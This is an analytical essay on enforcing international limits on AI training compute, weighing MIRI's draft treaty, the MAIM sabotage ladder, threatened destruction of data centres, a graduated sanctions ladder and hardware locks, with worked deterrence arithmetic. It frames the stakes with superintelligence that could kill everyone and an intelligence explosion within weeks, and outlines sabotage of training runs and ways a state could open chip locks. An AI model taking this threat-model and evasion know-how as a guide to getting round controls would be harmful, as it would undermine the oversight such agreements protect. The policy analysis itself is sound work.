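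Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described plans to share testing methods and set up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The plans made public therefore didn't include a sanction.

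Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That is a limit of a kind, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Even a memorandum on preventing military accidents was making slow progress (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

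Apart from sabotage, which needs no agreement, the sanctions suggested so far have not gone beyond proposals. Myerson's work suggests testing them by whether the limit is clear, whether the enforcer has the resolve to punish violations, whether it shows restraint towards those who comply, and whether others trust whoever judges compliance. He developed these ideas for conflicts between states in general, so applying them to compute extends his argument.

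### A treaty with fixed thresholds

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty to delay artificial superintelligence. They think such AI, which would be substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could kill everyone. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Existing models could receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility.

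These lines are fairly clear. The draft even specifies that 8-bit operations count as their 16-bit equivalent or their actual number, whichever is higher. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, work that needs the power of 16 H100s now would need only 0.6 of one in three years, so inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence. That line is harder to draw than a limit on chips, which inspectors can count, because somebody has to judge whether a mathematician's new method falls under the ban.

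A party that suspects a breach first notifies the suspect, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, for a challenge inspection. Once the council approves the request, the suspect must admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware and, except in emergencies, follow milder measures such as trade restrictions and visa bans.

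Inspectors could thus be inside a suspect site about six days after a complaint, plus however long the council takes to decide. That is quick compared with a response window of several months, but slow compared with the 15 days that an intelligence explosion might take in one of the previous section's scenarios.

The council is the weak point because it begins with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus. It could judge a complaint against a third country, but either member could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. Excluding the accused member from the vote wouldn't help, because the accuser would then decide alone. The parties would need at least one more judge, preferably from a country that depends on neither of them.

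The two powers would still have ways to stop each other. Each could refuse to approve a run the other had declared. Each could also take Protective Actions on its own authority if it had credible evidence of a dangerous violation. The council would review those actions, but either power could block a finding against itself, even if it had attacked without good reason.

The draft does more to restrain Protective Actions. A country that takes them must publish its reasons, targets and conditions for stopping as soon as security permits. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended, when the violator verifiably surrenders or destroys the relevant chips, or when the attacking country itself decides that the threat is over. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation,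 which might prevent a cycle of retaliation if they agree that the action was measured.

Under the draft's definitions, everyone must assume that unauthorized AI development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence. A training run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore in the same legal category as one of 10^26. Protective Actions must be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out bombing a data centre over a 10 per cent overrun. But the draft doesn't tie particular penalties to the size or number of breaches, so a party can't easily predict the penalty for a small one.

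A party that wants to leave must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips during that year. It can still face Protective Actions afterwards, whereas Canada escaped sanctions under the Kyoto Protocol by withdrawing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the prospect of sanctions. A government that leaves in order to race is also very unlikely to give up the chips it needs to do so.

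Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that a moratorium on AI would hold. They argue that armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and that without verification each side would continue in secret for fear that the other was doing so. MIRI's draft addresses the second objection with inspections and the threat of force. The first objection stands unless governments come to share MIRI's fear of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet, and the statements from Shenzhen give little sign that this has changed.

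### Sabotage without a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues propose relying on a threat that governments can make without signing an agreement. Under *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which either side could destroy the other even after being struck first. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the leading powers' position.

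Their example of an escalation ladder has five levels:

1. Spies read a developer's messages and enter its facilities.
2. Saboteurs steal a model or secretly degrade its training.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or power plants, or delete code.
4. Armed forces strike data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. The conflict spreads to many data centres or to targets unrelated to AI.

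A rival moves up the ladder if the lower levels don't stop the project. Escalation therefore depends on how hard the project is to stop, not on how far it exceeds a limit, so a modest project with excellent security could suffer a worse attack than a dangerous one with careless staff. The ladder also doesn't specify what the target must do to end an attack.

MAIM is strongest on resolve, at least at the lower levels of escalation, because secret sabotage carries little risk for the attacker and data centres are hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building them deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Attacking a power plant is much riskier for the attacker, so that threat is less credible.

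The line is much less clear than a FLOP threshold, because a project becomes a target if any rival judges that it poses an unacceptable risk. A developer that wants to avoid being targeted therefore has to guess what foreign intelligence services think of its work.

Poor observation makes this worse. Suppose a rival sabotages 80 per cent of the projects it considers dangerous, and a sabotaged developer loses 5. If the rival recognizes 70 per cent of dangerous projects but also mistakes 30 per cent of ordinary ones for dangerous, a dangerous project has a 56 per cent chance of being sabotaged and an ordinary one has a 24 per cent chance. Choosing the dangerous project then adds only 0.32 × 5 = 1.6 to the developer's expected loss, which is too little to deter a developer who would gain 2 from it. A developer who chooses an ordinary project still expects to lose 0.24 × 5 = 1.2.

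If inspections reduced the mistakes from 30 to 5 per cent, the added loss would rise to 2.6 and the ordinary developer's loss would fall to 0.2. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections, and suggest that AI systems might eventually carry them out without revealing secrets. They treat this transparency as a way to make MAIM more stable, but in this example sabotage doesn't deter anyone without inspections.

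Secrecy creates a further difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but they also value attacks that leave few traces because training runs are unpredictable and often go wrong anyway. A developer that blames its own software for a failed run will fix the software and try again, so the sabotage delays it without showing it that breaches are punished. A government may also mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage and retaliate against a rival that did nothing.

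MAIM could escalate because no neutral body can tell a state whether an attack on it is a limited penalty or the start of a war. If state A attacks state B's power plants to stop a training run, B must decide for itself. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that governments should explain their escalation ladders beforehand, prefer cyberattacks to missiles and build data centres far from cities. These measures would limit the damage from an attack, but B would still have to choose a response without a settled judgment on whether the first attack was justified.

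MAIM's main advantage is that states can use it without waiting for a treaty. It may also make a treaty more attractive, because a government that fears sabotage has a reason to open its data centres to inspectors. But the government would then need a promise that data centres that pass inspection won't be attacked, and MAIM by itself doesn't include one.

### Destroying the violator's data centres

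The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, relies mainly on threatening to destroy a violator's data centres. If each side can do this to the other, the result is *mutually assured compute destruction*.

Whether a government would really strike depends partly on how sure it is that its rival is guilty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B would lose 40 if A's breakout succeeded and 30 if B destroyed A's data centres, because A would destroy B's in return. B then gains by striking only if it is more than 75 per cent sure of A's guilt. With the usual monitor (p = 0.5, q = 0.05) and a 2 per cent chance of a breach before any alarm, one alarm raises the probability of guilt to 17 per cent and a second raises it to 67 per cent. B needs a third alarm in a row, which comes six months after the first if inspectors visit every quarter.

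The threat may still deter A, because A has much to lose. If A values a breakout at 10 and its data centres at 100, B needs to strike after only about 22 per cent of alarms to deter it. A also can't be sure that B will weigh the consequences calmly, and Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" depends on this kind of doubt.

The greater problem is the risk to a compliant A. If B strikes after 22 per cent of alarms, A has about a 1.1 per cent chance of losing its data centres at each quarterly check, or 36 per cent over ten years. Few governments would sign an agreement on those terms, and one that had signed might consider striking first.

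B can't undo the destruction if the alarm proves false, so it would be better to begin with reversible measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre or placing chips under neutral guard, and to reserve destruction for a violator that resists them. The parties should also agree in advance on what a country must show before it can rebuild. Otherwise the sanction has no end, and the violator has no reason to cooperate after the strike.

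Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement also objected that if researchers discover and publish a much more efficient way to train AI, a violator may not need large data centres, leaving nothing obvious to destroy. Another participant replied that Plan A includes significant efforts to slow such discoveries. One contributor to the project, like Forethought, would instead restrict the supply of compute, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. With fewer chips in the world, each side would also have less to lose in a mistaken strike.

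### A ladder with four steps

A more modest schedule might have four steps: a recount, a challenge inspection, a suspension of chip supply and a matched resumption of training. The table shows a version for a declared data centre, starting from a 2 per cent chance of guilt, as before. It assumes that a recount leaves 95 per cent of violators and 20 per cent of compliant parties under suspicion. It also assumes that an inspection then confirms 90 per cent of real breaches and wrongly finds a breach in 5 per cent of cases where there was none.

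| Step | Evidence needed | Chance of guilt | Time used | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recount** | One alarm | 17% | 5 days | Strike the alarm from the record |
| **Challenge inspection** | A recount that doesn't explain the alarm | 49% | 15 days | Publish a finding that clears the suspect |
| **Suspension of chip supply** | A neutral finding of a breach | 95% | Immediate, but slow to hurt | Release the chips held back |
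| **Matched resumption** | A breach that continues after the finding | At least 95% | Up to 30 days to restart | Both stop on the same day and lock up the new models |

Checking twice before imposing a penalty weakens deterrence only slightly. A violator has a 43 per cent chance of a confirmed finding at each quarterly check, and an 89 per cent chance within four checks. A penalty of 4.7 is enough to deter a gain of 2, compared with 4.4 if every alarm led to a penalty. A compliant party has only a 2 per cent chance of a wrongful finding in ten years. The follow-up check must use different evidence from the alarm, such as the data centre's own logs if a power meter raised it.

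The recount also reduces the number of challenge inspections needed. MIRI's draft allows 20 a year in each country. If a compliant country has 100 declared data centres and inspectors check each one every quarter, a false alarm rate of 5 per cent produces 20 false alarms a year, which would use up the whole quota. Recounts would clear 16 of them.

The parties need an inspection rule that the suspect can't veto. A quota on inspection requests protects the suspect from harassment, and a neutral panel could decide which requests to grant. Refusing access should count as a breach in itself, as Baker and colleagues suggest, and lead directly to the third step.

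Suspending chip supply is easy to reverse, but it works slowly. If a country's computing power doubles every nine months, a three-month suspension leaves it with 21 per cent less than it would have had. The country can still use every chip it already owns, so a suspension won't stop a training run that has begun. The suspension also has to cover rented computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting overseas data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

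Threatening to cut off China's supply of advanced chips can deter it from breaking a training limit only if complying would keep the supply open. In November 2026, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to these chips although there was no agreed training limit for China to break. If such restrictions apply whatever China does, they can't also punish a breach. To use chip supply as a sanction, the United States would first have to promise China a certain supply for as long as it complied. China would also have to want the chips. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to develop its own.

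China can similarly restrict exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and military equipment. On 24 November it extended a pause on those restrictions, although its Commerce Ministry had complained that the new American chip rules violated understandings between the two presidents. A researcher at the ministry said China was showing patience but could still act later. With an agreed schedule, both sides would at least know which restrictions were a penalty and what would end them.

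In the last step, the injured party resumes training up to the level the violator has reached. If the cap is 10^25 FLOP and inspectors find a run of 3 × 10^25, the other side may train a model with up to 3 × 10^25. Matching a published figure makes the response easier to recognize as a penalty rather than a new breach. In Iklé's terms, this response is only restorative, so the suspension should continue until the violator has accepted some further loss.

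Matched resumption is also the hardest step to reverse, because even if both countries stop training and lock up the new models, their engineers will remember what they learned. And a government that thinks larger models endanger everybody won't want to train one as a punishment. For somebody with MIRI's view of superintelligence, the fourth step would have to be disabling the violator's chips instead.

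A response could take 50 days if the parties take the steps one after another, but it takes about 35 if the injured party prepares to restart as soon as the recount fails. That should fit within a window of several months, though in Gan's example one month of delay shortened the agreement's life by about four months. The ladder would be far too slow for a large undeclared data centre that might achieve a breakout within weeks. In that case, the first step should be an immediate inspection, with the power off until the inspectors finish.

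### Limits built into the hardware

If a chip can't take part in a forbidden run, nobody has to decide whether to punish its owner. MIRI's draft already uses a simple version of this idea. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a single group of chips small enough to escape monitoring is too slow to be much use to a violator. But a hundred such groups could together do it in 18 days if they lost no time communicating, so the draft limits the speed of the connections between unmonitored groups.

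Controls built into chips could be more precise. They might report a chip's location or block large training jobs that don't have permission. Scher and colleagues want to develop such controls to allow more uses of AI with fewer inspections, but they don't think today's chips are secure enough. Systems for remotely proving what a chip is doing are at an early stage, and an owner whose chips nobody can locate might not install the necessary software.

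A lock can replace most sanctions against companies and careless users, but not those against a capable state, which may learn how to open it. If the lock stops nine attempts in ten at random, an attempted breach that would have brought a gain of 2 brings only 0.2 on average. The penalty needed to deter it then falls from 4.7 to about 0.5, provided inspectors still notice attempts as often as before. But a government that learns how to open the lock can open it every time, so the gain returns to 2. If tampering also hides the run, so that inspectors confirm only one breach in ten, the necessary penalty rises to about 20.

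A lock can also be triggered by mistake, but a false alarm would interrupt a permitted run instead of starting a dispute between governments. That advantage depends on who controls the lock. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches as a way to make MAIM more stable. If both countries must agree to turn off a data centre, the suspect can refuse, as it can in MIRI's council. Letting either country act alone would allow it to shut down a rival's data centre that has kept to the limit. Giving control to a neutral party would avoid both problems, but hackers would have good reason to attack that party.

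The surest way to prevent a breakout is to have fewer chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough for a breakout. Other countries would have much longer to notice and respond, so they could start with mild penalties. Scher and colleagues chose a more permissive treaty so that people could keep the benefits of existing AI, but it relies on inspectors and on governments willing to act.
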